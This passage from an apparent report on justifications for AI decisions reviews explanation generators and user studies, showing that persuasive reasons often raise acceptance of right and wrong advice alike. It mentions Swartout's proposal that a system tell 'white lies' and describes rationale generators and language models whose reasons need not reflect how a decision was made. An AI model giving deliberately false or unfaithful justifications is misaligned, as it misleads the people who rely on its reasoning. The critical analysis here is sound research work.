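The best evidence for the approach came from building XPLAIN. The older program treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as a condition that increases sensitivity to digitalis. XPLAIN could not generate code for this, because the disease did not add to the drug's effect in the way the principle required. Swartout returned to the medical literature and found that the older program was wrong. Myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up, and the program should have handled it in a different calculation. Like the lender's program that produces a letter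 only when the income is too low, XPLAIN could fail to find a reason, so the reasons it did find are better evidence.

Swartout suggested that future versions of the program might tell "white lies", as teachers do, by first describing an older, simpler rule and then correcting it once the user had understood. Darlington's *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* cites a 1995 experiment with auditors as evidence that justification improves users' attitudes to advice more than other kinds of explanation do.

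### Turning a model's weights into a narrative

XPLAIN depended on experts who could write down their principles. A machine learning model has only weights learned from data, and seeing them does not help a layperson judge whether a prediction is sensible. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) therefore presents a generator that turns the weights into a short text about the evidence.

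The method applies to linear classifiers, which compute a score for each possible class *y* and choose the class with the highest score:

score(y) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Each x is the value of a feature, such as the applicant's number of defaults, and each θ is the coefficient the model has learned for that feature and class. Biran and McKeown calculate two quantities for each feature:

effect = coefficient × the feature's value in this case

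importance = coefficient × the feature's average value in the class

The effect is what the feature contributed to this prediction. The importance is the feature's average contribution across the training examples in the class.

The generator then sorts both quantities into "high" and "low". It takes the features with positive importance and finds the smallest set that accounts for at least 75% of the total. The cut-off lies halfway between the least important feature in that set and the most important one outside it. The generator treats negative features separately in the same way, and applies the cut-offs to the effects as well. Combining the two quantities gives each feature a role:

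| Effect in this case | High importance, in favour | Low importance | High importance, against |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, in favour | Normal evidence | Exceptional evidence | Contrarian evidence |
| Low | Missing evidence | Negligible | Missing counter-evidence |
| High, against | Contrarian counter-evidence | Exceptional counter-evidence | Normal counter-evidence |

Suppose a lender's model predicts that an applicant will default, using the following invented figures.

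| Feature | Coefficient | Class average | Importance | Applicant's value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past defaults | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt as a share of income | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Recent credit applications | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 12 | 1.2 |

The importances add up to 2.8. Past defaults and debt make up 86% of the total, so they form the important set, and the cut-off is 0.8, halfway between 1.2 and 0.4. Debt is normal evidence, because it usually matters and it matters here. The credit applications are exceptional evidence, because they rarely matter much but do here. Past defaults are missing evidence, because the model usually relies on them to predict a default and this applicant has none.

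That last role is the most useful one for a loan officer. An ordinary list of contributions would put the defaults at zero and probably leave them out. The generator includes them, so the officer can see that this prediction lacks its usual support. Biran and McKeown believed they were the first to include missing evidence in a justification. They add that missing evidence can point either way, since the remaining evidence may be unusually strong.

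The program leaves negligible features out of the text and writes a sentence about each of the others, using one of five templates for that feature's role. One template for normal evidence contains the phrase "exhibits typical evidence in support of the prediction". The program can also add sentences from Wikipedia that define a feature or explain why it might matter. It orders the sentences using a statistical model of how sentences follow one another, and inserts connecting phrases such as "in addition". Each time it uses a phrase, it halves the chance of using that phrase again.

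The generator therefore has full access to the decision process when the model is linear. For a neural network it would need a linear approximation like LIME's, and the text would be only as faithful as the approximation. Even with a linear model, if several features measure nearly the same thing, each may have a small weight, and the text can then omit evidence that was important in combination. The Wikipedia sentences make the text more readable but give no reason to believe the prediction, since a definition of the price/earnings ratio is just as true when the prediction is wrong.

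### The stock experiment

Biran and McKeown tested the generator on a model that predicted whether a share price would rise or fall over ten business days. The model used 23 features and had been right 58.5% of the time in an earlier check. Thirty-three crowd workers with no special experience of investment or machine learning saw predictions for anonymised S&P 500 companies and decided whether to buy or avoid each stock. The two who made the most virtual money received bonuses. Each prediction came with a chart of the main features' effects, the generated text, both, or neither. The workers gave 1,948 answers.

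| | None | Chart | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices (accuracy) | 23.85% | 28.67% | 29.1% | 32.17% |
| Purchases that rose (precision) | 56.57% | 63.16% | 64.57% | 68.09% |
| Rising stocks bought (recall) | 15.51% | 23.27% | 22.71% | 26.59% |
| Agreement with the model | 85.22% | 81.93% | 83.98% | 81.31% |
| Found the information helpful | 45.79% | 78.44% | 75.36% | 84.39% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.54 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 3.38 |

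Justifications made people more accurate and slightly less likely to agree with the model. Biran and McKeown take this as a sign that the text gave people enough information to recognise some wrong predictions. Accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the chart and the text, but adding the text to the chart significantly improved it.

The accuracy figures look strange, however, because tossing a coin would have given about 50%. The first three rows of the table are enough to work out why. Let *r* be the share of stocks that rose. The wrong choices are the rising stocks that people avoided plus the falling ones they bought, so

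1 − accuracy = r × (1 − recall) + r × recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the group without justifications, this gives

r = 0.7615 / (0.8449 + 0.1551 × 0.4343 / 0.5657) = 0.7615 / 0.964 ≈ 0.79

The other three columns also give 79%. They should agree, because the 1,948 answers include one for each of the model's 487 predictions in each of the four conditions.

About 79% of the stocks rose, so someone who bought every stock would have been right 79% of the time. The best group was right 32% of the time. Only 68% of the stocks it bought rose, which is worse than picking at random. Biran and McKeown describe the participants as fearful investors who rarely bought, but the model's wrong predictions also contributed to the poor results. In the group without justifications, participants were right 24% of the time and rejected 15% of the predictions. Each correct prediction was either followed,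 which made the participant right, or rejected, so the model was right about at most 39% of the stocks.

Because the model was mostly wrong, the experiment accidentally tested how people respond to a bad adviser. The results are mildly encouraging. Between the first condition and the last, rejections rose by 3.9 percentage points and correct choices by 8.3. The predictions were the same in both conditions, so people must have rejected more wrong predictions (about 6 points more) and fewer right ones (about 2 points fewer), which is a real improvement in appropriate reliance. But people with the full justification still agreed with the model 81% of the time, and in 84% of cases they said the information had helped.

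These calculations rely on the published figures, which are not entirely consistent. According to the paper, the model predicted rises and falls about equally often. Yet in the first condition people bought only about 22% of the stocks and disagreed with the model 15% of the time, so the model could have predicted a rise for at most 37%. Mueller and colleagues urge XAI researchers to report their procedures and measures as fully as experimental psychologists do, which would help to explain discrepancies like this one. All the outcomes also come from the same two weeks in July 2016, so they reflect one market movement more than they do 487 separate tests.

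Even so, the study recorded whether people chose correctly as well as whether they were satisfied, which most builders of such systems have not done. Nobody could have known from the bottom two rows of the table alone that the participants were doing so badly.

### Justifying a plan

A planning agent, such as a delivery robot or a navigation app, chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The system that generates its justifications can usually access the options the agent compared and the value it assigned to each, so a faithful justification is easy to produce.

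Suppose a navigation app has to choose between two routes. Route A takes 10 minutes, with a 5% chance of a 20-minute delay. Route B always takes 12 minutes. The expected time for A is

10 + 0.05 × 20 = 11 minutes

The app chooses A and gives the reason that A is faster on average. This is exactly why it chose A. But if the true chance of a delay is 15%, the expected time is

10 + 0.15 × 20 = 13 minutes

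and the app should have chosen B. The justification is completely faithful and the choice is still wrong, because the mistake is in a number that the planner took for granted. The choice would be right for any chance of delay below 10%, so it would help the driver more to see the 5% estimate than to hear again that A is faster.

Experience corrects such a mistake only slowly. If the true chance of a delay is 15%, a driver who takes route A 20 times still has about an 18% chance of meeting at most one delay, which would fit the app's estimate of one in 20. The goal can also be wrong. A driver whose train leaves in 15 minutes should take B even if the app's estimate is accurate, because they would never miss the train on B but would miss it one time in 20 on A.

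In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) tested how people respond to reasons of this kind. Their generator takes a robot's plan for crossing a grid and compares the expected results of the available moves at each square. In one example, moving east leaves about 5.7 expected steps to the destination and moving south leaves about 9.7. If the difference is larger than a chosen threshold, the square is "critical", and the generator can limit its explanation to critical squares. It can also add a reason for the move, either that it gives the shortest route or that it leaves the most flexibility later.

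Chen and colleagues showed 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk three maps, each in seven versions, six with different explanations and one with none. Participants rated how well they understood each version and how much they trusted it to be correct. Adding "because it leads to the shortest route" raised trust significantly compared with only stating the move. Giving flexibility as the reason made almost no difference. Describing only the critical squares lowered trust compared with listing every move, although the omitted squares did not affect the outcome. The researchers suggest that the full list looked better supported because it appeared to contain more information.

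Every route in the study was optimal, so the claim about the shortest route was always true. The results therefore show that people like a reason that refers to the goal, but not whether they would have noticed a false one. A program could give the same reason for any route. The study also measured trust in the explanation, which differs slightly from trust in the robot. In the navigation example, a driver could rightly believe the app's statement of why it chose A, even though relying on that choice would be a mistake.

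### Generators trained on human text

Other researchers have taught neural networks to write justifications by imitating people. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, did this for a classifier that identifies bird species from photographs. A second network receives the visual features the classifier extracted and the species it chose, then writes a sentence saying, for example, that the bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck and a red eye.

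The network learned from descriptions of bird photographs written by people who were not trying to explain a classification. Training also rewarded sentences from which another program could predict the species. This made the network more likely to mention features that distinguish one species from another and to skip those that many birds share.

Hendricks and colleagues state that their system produces justifications, which they contrast with "introspective" explanations of what happened inside the classifier. They argue that justifications may be more useful to non-experts. Their generator receives the features the classifier extracted from the image and the classifier's conclusion, but no information about how the classifier got from one to the other, so the red eye mentioned in a sentence may have played no part in the decision. The researchers scored the sentences on their similarity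 to human descriptions and on how well they identified the species, and asked experienced birdwatchers to rank them. These tests cannot show whether the classifier used the features in the sentence.

*Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), a follow-up by Hendricks and other colleagues, identified a more serious problem, which is that generators of this kind sometimes mention features that are typical of the species but absent from the photograph. If the classifier mistakes another bird for a grebe, the generator may mention a red eye that the bird does not have. The follow-up added a component that checks each phrase against the image and favours sentences that match it. This should make it harder to justify a wrong answer convincingly. Readers can also look at the photograph themselves, an advantage a loan applicant does not have.

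Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Rationalization*, gave their generator even less access. They recorded people thinking aloud while playing *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. They then trained a network of the kind used to translate between languages to turn the state of the game and the chosen move into a remark a player might make. They wanted to account for the agent's behaviour as if a person had done it.

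The agent chose moves by estimating future rewards, but the generator did not receive these estimates. If two agents made the same move in the same position for different reasons, the generator would give both the same rationale. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that rationales need not reveal the true decision process, but argued that they are quick to produce and easy for non-experts to understand. In a user study, people preferred an agent that gave rationales to one that only announced its moves.

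A second paper, *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), used a larger collection of human remarks and trained the generator to write in two styles, one brief and one that considered the whole board. Participants rated the rationales for qualities such as human-likeness and adequate justification, and rated their confidence in the agent. They tended to prefer the more detailed style. But the agent chose its moves using reward estimates that neither the participants nor the generator had access to, so a rating of "adequate" could only reflect how a justification sounded.

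### Language models that write their own reasons

Large language models have made fluent justifications easy to produce. One use continues Biran and McKeown's work without the templates. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me a story!*, gave a language model the SHAP values for a prediction and asked it to write a narrative. More than 90% of the general audience they surveyed found these narratives convincing. In a credit-scoring test, people answered comprehension questions correctly more often with the narratives than with the SHAP values alone.

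The second result is more valuable because it shows that the text conveyed something, while the first could be true of any well-written account. The language model here receives the attributions but has no access to the workings of the predictive model. It can also add reasons of its own, such as that a steady job suggests a reliable income. That may be true in general, but a SHAP value shows only that the feature lowered the score.

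In other cases, the language model both makes the decision and justifies it. If a user asks for reasons after the answer, the same network that produced the answer writes them, and it can draw on the internal calculations it made at the time. This gives it far more access to the decision process than the *Frogger* generator had. But ordinary training does not require the model to report those calculations. It learns to continue a text plausibly and to give responses that people rate highly, and a good argument for the answer satisfies both requirements whether or not it played any role in producing the answer.

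Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the text can influence the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained one. The company rewarded the first version for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The model's score on a demanding mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The rewards did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound, so a faulty argument that reached the right answer earned as much as a valid one.

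The resulting text was often hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For the released model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. It found that this slightly reduced performance, but accepted the loss because people prefer readable text. The reasoning that readers see is therefore shaped partly by training to solve problems and partly by training to be readable. Researchers have to test the model itself to find out whether this reasoning also describes what produced the answer.

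## Experiments that measure whether people accept a justified decision

By the 1990s expert systems had spread from medicine into accounting and manufacturing, and business researchers began to test whether justifications made people accept the systems' advice. Most of these experiments, and many later ones, measured success by the user's belief in the conclusion, willingness to act on it, satisfaction, or stated trust.

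### Auditors and students

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) reports the experiment with auditors that Darlington cites. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system in a laboratory, and Ye and Johnson examined how three types of explanation changed the auditors' beliefs about its conclusions. Such a system might conclude, for example, that a company has set aside too little money to cover bills its customers will never pay.

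- A *trace* lists the steps. The program compared this year's unpaid invoices with last year's, found a rise of 30%, and applied its rule for rises above 20%.
- A *justification* gives the reason behind the rule. When unpaid invoices grow much faster than sales, customers are probably struggling to pay, so more of the debts will go bad.
- A *strategy* explanation describes the overall plan. The program examines the largest balances first and then looks for the cause of any unusual change.

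Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification changed their attitudes most. The sample was small, at twenty people, but they were professionals judging conclusions in their own field, unlike the participants in most later experiments.

Ye and Johnson expected the result to hold in fields that resemble auditing, where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences, and are hard to verify. An auditor may have to wait a year to learn whether the customers paid, so on the day of the decision the justification is a large part of the available evidence. The auditor can reasonably give it weight, but if it is misleading, nothing else is likely to correct the mistake in time. The experiment established that justifications changed the auditors' beliefs, but it did not establish whether the new beliefs were more accurate.

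Everett (1994) had reported a similar result a year earlier in a thesis, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*. Everett gave 260 students a simulated system for matching products to manufacturing processes and varied the content of its explanations. Statements of fact helped the students clarify things, traces helped them reproduce the reasoning, and justifications led them to accept the advice. Everett concluded that acceptance of an expert system may depend on whether it justifies its advice.

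The justifications also affected ratings of things unrelated to them, such as how easy the system was to use. Everett presents this as a sign of how important justifications are. But if a paragraph about manufacturing strategy can change what students think of an interface, their other answers may partly reflect a general liking for the system, and a higher trust score may reflect only that liking.

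### Why arguments persuade

Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the experiments of this period in *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999) and offered a theory of why justifications work. They drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided everyday arguments into parts. In the auditing example, the *claim* is that the company has set aside too little. The *data* are the figures for invoices and sales. The *warrant* connecting them is the generalisation that invoices outpace sales when customers are struggling. The *backing* is whatever supports the warrant, such as records from earlier recessions. MYCIN could print its data and rules but had no backing for the rules, and XPLAIN was designed to supply that backing.

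Gregor and Benbasat predicted that explanations with adequate backing would be more persuasive and would lead to greater trust, agreement, satisfaction and acceptance. They expected users to accept the explanation and "possibly" the whole system. They also expected people to ignore explanations that take too much effort to reach, which fits Everett's finding that a single extra keystroke could affect whether students looked at one. Rubin and Benbasat (2023) later applied the theory to a newer kind of advice system in *Using Toulmin's Argumentation Model to Enhance Trust in Analytics-Based Advice Giving Systems*.

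A complete argument is useful to an expert because the reader can challenge each part. An auditor who knows that the company has just given its customers longer to pay can reject the warrant. But an argument can have all four parts and still contain errors, as it would if the program had read the sales figure from the wrong column.

Psychologists have found that explaining a claim can make it seem more likely, regardless of its merits. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation*, Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977) asked people to read a psychiatric patient's case history and explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide or a campaign for political office. Participants then thought the event more probable, even when they knew that the experimenters had made it up. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed many results of this kind,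 known as the *explanation effect*. Koehler argued that people who explain a claim temporarily assume it is true, notice the evidence that fits, and then find it harder to see the case any other way. The effect is weaker when people are also asked to explain the opposite outcome.

These participants composed their own explanations, and reading one supplied by a computer may affect people less. If the effect carries over, it would raise belief in good and bad conclusions alike, moving the likelihood ratio of a convincing justification towards 1. Researchers could check this by having some of the auditors read an equally careful case for the opposite conclusion. If those auditors also came to believe what they read, the justifications were persuading people without helping them tell good conclusions from bad ones.

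### Recommending films and books

Recommender systems gave researchers something that auditing lacked, because people can try a recommended film or book and find out whether they like it.

*Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2000) studied MovieLens, a film recommendation site at the University of Minnesota that predicted how much a user would like a film from the ratings of "neighbours", other users with similar tastes. In an online survey, 78 users saw recommendations with 21 explanations and rated how likely they would be to see each film on a seven-point scale. The most persuasive explanation was a simple bar chart of the neighbours' ratings, grouped into good, middling and bad. Some of the more complicated displays scored lower than giving no explanation.

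A statement that MovieLens had predicted the user's ratings correctly 80% of the time in the past did almost as well as the bar chart. Like the track records discussed earlier, this statement is evidence of trustworthiness, but it is the same for every film, so it cannot help anyone choose between films. Herlocker and colleagues then tested whether explanations helped people pick films they would enjoy, but could not show that the explanations helped.

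In *Explaining Recommendations*, Bilgic and Mooney (2005) argued that earlier work had confused two aims. An explanation can *promote* an item, so that people want it, or help them judge accurately how much they will like it. They called the second aim satisfaction, meaning satisfaction with the item after trying it. In most of the other experiments here, satisfaction means liking the explanation or the system.

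They tested 34 people on a book recommender, using a before-and-after design:

1. The participant rated some familiar books, and the system chose a new one to recommend.
2. The participant saw an explanation of the recommendation, with the title and author hidden, and rated the book on that basis alone.
3. The participant rated it again in the same way with each of the other explanations.
4. The participant then "tried" the book by reading about it on Amazon, since nobody could finish a book during the experiment, and gave it a final rating.

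For each explanation, the error is

error = rating from the explanation − rating after trying the book

An average error above zero means that the explanation led people to rate books too highly at first. An average of zero doesn't show that the explanation was informative, because the errors could also cancel out if it led people to give every book the same middling score. Bilgic and Mooney therefore also checked whether the early ratings rose and fell with the final ones.

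People who saw the bar chart of neighbours' ratings, the winner in the MovieLens survey, overrated the books by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale, and their ratings had almost no correlation with their later opinions. Two other styles did better. One listed words from the book's description that matched the participant's tastes, and the other listed the participant's own past ratings that had most influenced the recommendation. With these styles, the average error was about zero, and the early ratings correlated modestly with the final ones.

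The bar chart would fail because the system chooses books based on whether the neighbours liked them. The chart therefore looks favourable for nearly every book the system recommends, including the ones this reader will dislike. It is persuasive and faithful to the system's method, but nearly useless for telling good recommendations from bad.

The final rating was an imperfect standard because an Amazon page is partly meant to sell the book. But the test compared what an explanation led people to expect with what they thought once they knew more, which the survey of willingness to see a film did not do. A lender could make this comparison only for loans it granted.

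### Explanations with nothing in them

An experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues (1978) suggests that even an empty justification sometimes persuades people. A researcher approached people at a library photocopier and asked to go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which applies to everyone at a photocopier. For a larger request, people did respond to the content of the reason.

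*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, which described how the app used age, weight and height to work out calorie needs. The other ten saw "placebic" ones, such as a request for details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

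| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| "I believe the app and its algorithm is trustworthy" (median) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| The explanations made the algorithm more understandable (median) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues conclude that empty, or "placebic", explanations may produce levels of trust similar to real ones. They suggest that future studies use a placebic explanation as the baseline, because a comparison with no explanation cannot separate the effect of the content from the effect of being given a reason. This is good advice, but their own evidence is less convincing. On the most direct question about trust, the placebic explanation closed only half of the gap between no explanation and a real one. The groups were also tiny. If explanations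 made no difference and four of 20 people would have picked the salad anyway, chance would put all four in the same group of ten about 9% of the time.

The placebo explanation also had some content. When participants chose a meal, it told them that the recommended one would work best because the algorithm had calculated it. The reason is vacuous, but it came with a promise of a better result. All four people in this group who chose the salad explained that they wanted the best possible result for the mother. They may have believed the promise and ignored the vacuous reason.

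Other researchers have since used placebo explanations. *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, by Ooge, Kato and Verbert, compared real explanations, placebo explanations and no explanations among 37 adolescents on a mathematics learning platform. It found that explanations could increase the adolescents' initial trust in the exercises the platform recommended.

### Accuracy against faithfulness

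Papenmeier and colleagues varied both the quality of the system and the explanation, so their experiment can show which of the two people respond to. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive, then labelled them again with a classifier's verdict beside each one. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. It highlighted the words that had mattered most to its decision, random words, or nothing. Of 327 people recruited, 286 gave usable answers.

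The table shows average stated trust from a 19-item questionnaire. It also shows how often participants switched from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one, as a share of their opportunities to do so.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighting | Stated trust (1 to 5) | Switched to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
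| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |

Highlighting words never raised stated trust, and with the best classifier it lowered trust even when the highlights were faithful. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that the words that matter statistically to a model are not always the ones a person would choose, so an accurate explanation can be disconcerting. The classifier's accuracy affected trust far more than highlighting did. No explanation raised trust in the classifier that was nearly always wrong, which was the right result.

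This result may differ from Ye and Johnson's because the tasks were very different. Anyone can judge whether a tweet is offensive, and the participants had already done this themselves, so they could see how good the classifier was. Ye and Johnson's auditors had no such way to check the system's answers. Together, the two experiments suggest that explanations influence belief most when people are least able to check the answer. The explanations also differed, since the tweet classifier's were a few highlighted words, which explain a verdict without arguing for it.

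The last column of the table shows that people who saw faithful highlighting on the best classifier followed its mistakes six times as often as those who saw none, even though they reported less trust. Papenmeier and colleagues are cautious about this measure. Each set of tweets contained only about one mistake by that classifier, and there were about 32 people in each condition, so the 36% represents a dozen people at most. Still, the gap between reported trust and behaviour was statistically significant, which is a reason not to treat a trust score as a record of behaviour.

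Papenmeier and colleagues made the worst classifier by training the best one on reversed labels, so its answers were just as predictable, and anyone could have used it by doing the opposite. Participants still rated it much less predictable, so their ratings of predictability seem to have partly reflected accuracy.

Random words are easy to recognise as nonsense. The experiment did not include highlighting that looked sensible but was unrelated to the classifier's decision, and Papenmeier and colleagues name this as a question for future research. This case matters most for justifications because a generated paragraph is usually plausible whether or not it is faithful.

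### Experiments since 2025

Newer experiments still give conflicting results on whether explanations raise trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) concerned a method for finding good settings in a small number of trials. Total scores on a trust questionnaire rose significantly from a baseline phase, whether the explanation took the form of rules, pictures or ordinary language. Familiarity scores also rose, so growing experience with the system may account for some of the increase over the baseline.

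The closest successor to the nutrition study is *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). It had 189 participants in three equal groups and, unlike the nutrition study, tested what they had learned. Participants chose the age at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the public pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments for fewer years, so the best age depends on how long a person will live and whether they have a spouse. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. They then faced ten new cases without help, for a bonus that depended on accuracy.

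One group saw only the answers. Another also saw placebic explanations, such as that filing at 70 gives this person the most benefits in the long run. The third group saw what the researchers call actionable explanations, such as that this person has a long lifespan and so should file later to increase the monthly payments. Both kinds of explanation support the answer, but only the actionable kind includes a reason that a participant could apply to somebody else.

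In the test, the group with actionable explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, against 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group with no explanations. The advantage over the placebic group was statistically significant. Compared with the group given no explanations, the actionable group earned significantly larger bonuses, but its errors were not significantly smaller. Yet participants were equally satisfied with the agent that gave them reasons and the one that gave them none. Shymanski and colleagues tested whether the difference in satisfaction was smaller than half a point on a seven-point scale and found that it was, though the result only just reached significance.

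The placebo did not reproduce all of the earlier effect. The researchers had expected empty explanations to make people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanations, but they did not. People who made smaller errors in the test were more satisfied with practice and felt it had prepared them better, whichever explanations they had read. Satisfaction with the agent was not significantly related to performance. A developer who compared the two agents only by how much users liked them would have had no reason to prefer the one that taught users something.

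The agent's answers in this experiment were always right. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, instead tested whether explanations could lead people to trust the better of two answers. They showed 21 crowd workers pairs of responses from a system that searches documents and summarises what it finds. One response was based on relevant passages, while the other covered only one aspect of the topic or came from the language model's memory with no source. The workers judged the better response more trustworthy in 84 of 300 comparisons, and in 165 after they saw explanations of where each response came from or what it left out.

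This is a large improvement, and it shows that stated trust can follow quality when the explanations contain the right information. But the explanations were designed to be truthful, and the weaker response came with a plain statement of its defects, such as having no traceable origin. A system can include such a statement only if it can detect the defect and its developers are willing to admit it. Even with these warnings, the workers did not prefer the better response in 135 comparisons. In their comments, they mentioned clarity, practical suggestions and specific examples, and some dismissed sources as irrelevant to matters of opinion.

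Professionals may be harder to persuade. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a prototype that suggests changes to a hospital ward's rota, such as giving a nurse the day off when a shift is likely to have too many staff. It gave a brief reason for each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The program scores rotas by adding up penalties for bad staffing and broken rules, and the reason named the penalty that the change would reduce most. The reason was therefore both a justification and a faithful, if partial, explanation. Nurses and shift planners liked the explanations, but seeing them did not significantly affect how much advice they accepted or how confident they were in their decisions.

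The planners could see the full rota, with staffing levels and rule violations marked, so they could assess a proposed change without the one-sentence explanation beside it. An unchanged acceptance rate doesn't show whether the explanation did no harm to planners who were already accepting good suggestions and declining bad ones, or failed to help planners who were choosing badly.

### What acceptance leaves out

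The difficulty is general, and a little arithmetic shows how large it can be. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time. Then

overall acceptance = 0.8 × acceptance of right advice + 0.2 × acceptance of wrong advice

An experimenter who records only that people accepted 70% of the advice cannot tell how often they accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. If 80% of the advice was right, they may have accepted 85% of the right advice and 10% of the wrong advice, or 65% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice. In the first case, 97% of the advice they accepted was right, compared with only 74% in the second, where they would have done better to accept everything. Adding more participants would not show which case occurred.

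Questionnaires add another uncertainty, because what people report may not match what they do. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI support, stated trust correlated with following the system's advice at r = 0.425, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much people relied on the advice. Participants who trusted the system less tended to look at the underlying evidence more, and one recalled, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A justification that raised this person's trust score might have removed their reason to check.

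*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) showed each participant eight problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics. The AI system's answer was wrong for four of them, so acceptance of right and wrong advice could be measured separately.

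## Experiments that compare justified decisions that are right and wrong

Experimenters can directly test whether justifications help people judge an AI's advice by deliberately including some wrong advice. If justifications help, the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice should be wider when they see justifications than when they don't. If both rates rise together, the justifications have only made people more compliant.

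Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, explain why earlier results looked better than they were. Previous studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best human-AI team. Anything that makes people defer to the AI will help then. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%. A justification that persuades the person to accept every AI answer raises their accuracy to 90%, even if they learn nothing about any particular case. If the AI is also right only 70% of the time, accepting every answer doesn't improve accuracy, and the pair can do better only if the person is selective about which answers to accept.

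Bansal and colleagues used three datasets and an AI about as accurate as their participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

For questions with two possible answers, the arithmetic is

accuracy = p × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

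where p is the share of the advice that is right. If justifications raise acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount, accuracy goes up when p is above one half and down when it is below. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people have become better judges.

The same figures give a rough likelihood ratio, which is the share of right advice that people followed divided by the share of wrong advice they followed. The ratio counts everyone who followed the advice as convinced by it, although some would have given the same answer anyway. It also averages over people and depends on how hard the questions were. The ratios below are therefore more useful for comparing conditions within an experiment than for comparing experiments.

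### Reasons and sources from a language model

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from an AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of reasons, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants did not learn during the experiment which answers were right.

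Kim and colleagues call the paragraphs explanations, but they specify that these describe why an answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it. This report calls them justifications. To produce them, the researchers gave ChatGPT an answer and asked why it was correct, using the same wording for right and wrong answers. This closely resembles the lender's program that receives a refusal and writes the best case it can for refusing.

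| | Answer only | With reasons | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Rough likelihood ratio | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| Rating of the justification, right answers (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Rating of the justification, wrong answers (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

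The first two ratios are below 1 because people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answer usually looked more likely. Reasons raised the ratio a little, partly because agreement with wrong answers was already too high to grow much. Average accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

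The ratings measure more directly how convincing the reasons were. Participants gave an average of 5.52 to the reasons for right answers and 5.51 to the reasons for wrong ones, so they could learn almost nothing about whether an answer was right from how convincing they found the reasons. Reasons also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a further question, from 71% to 28% when the answer was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong.

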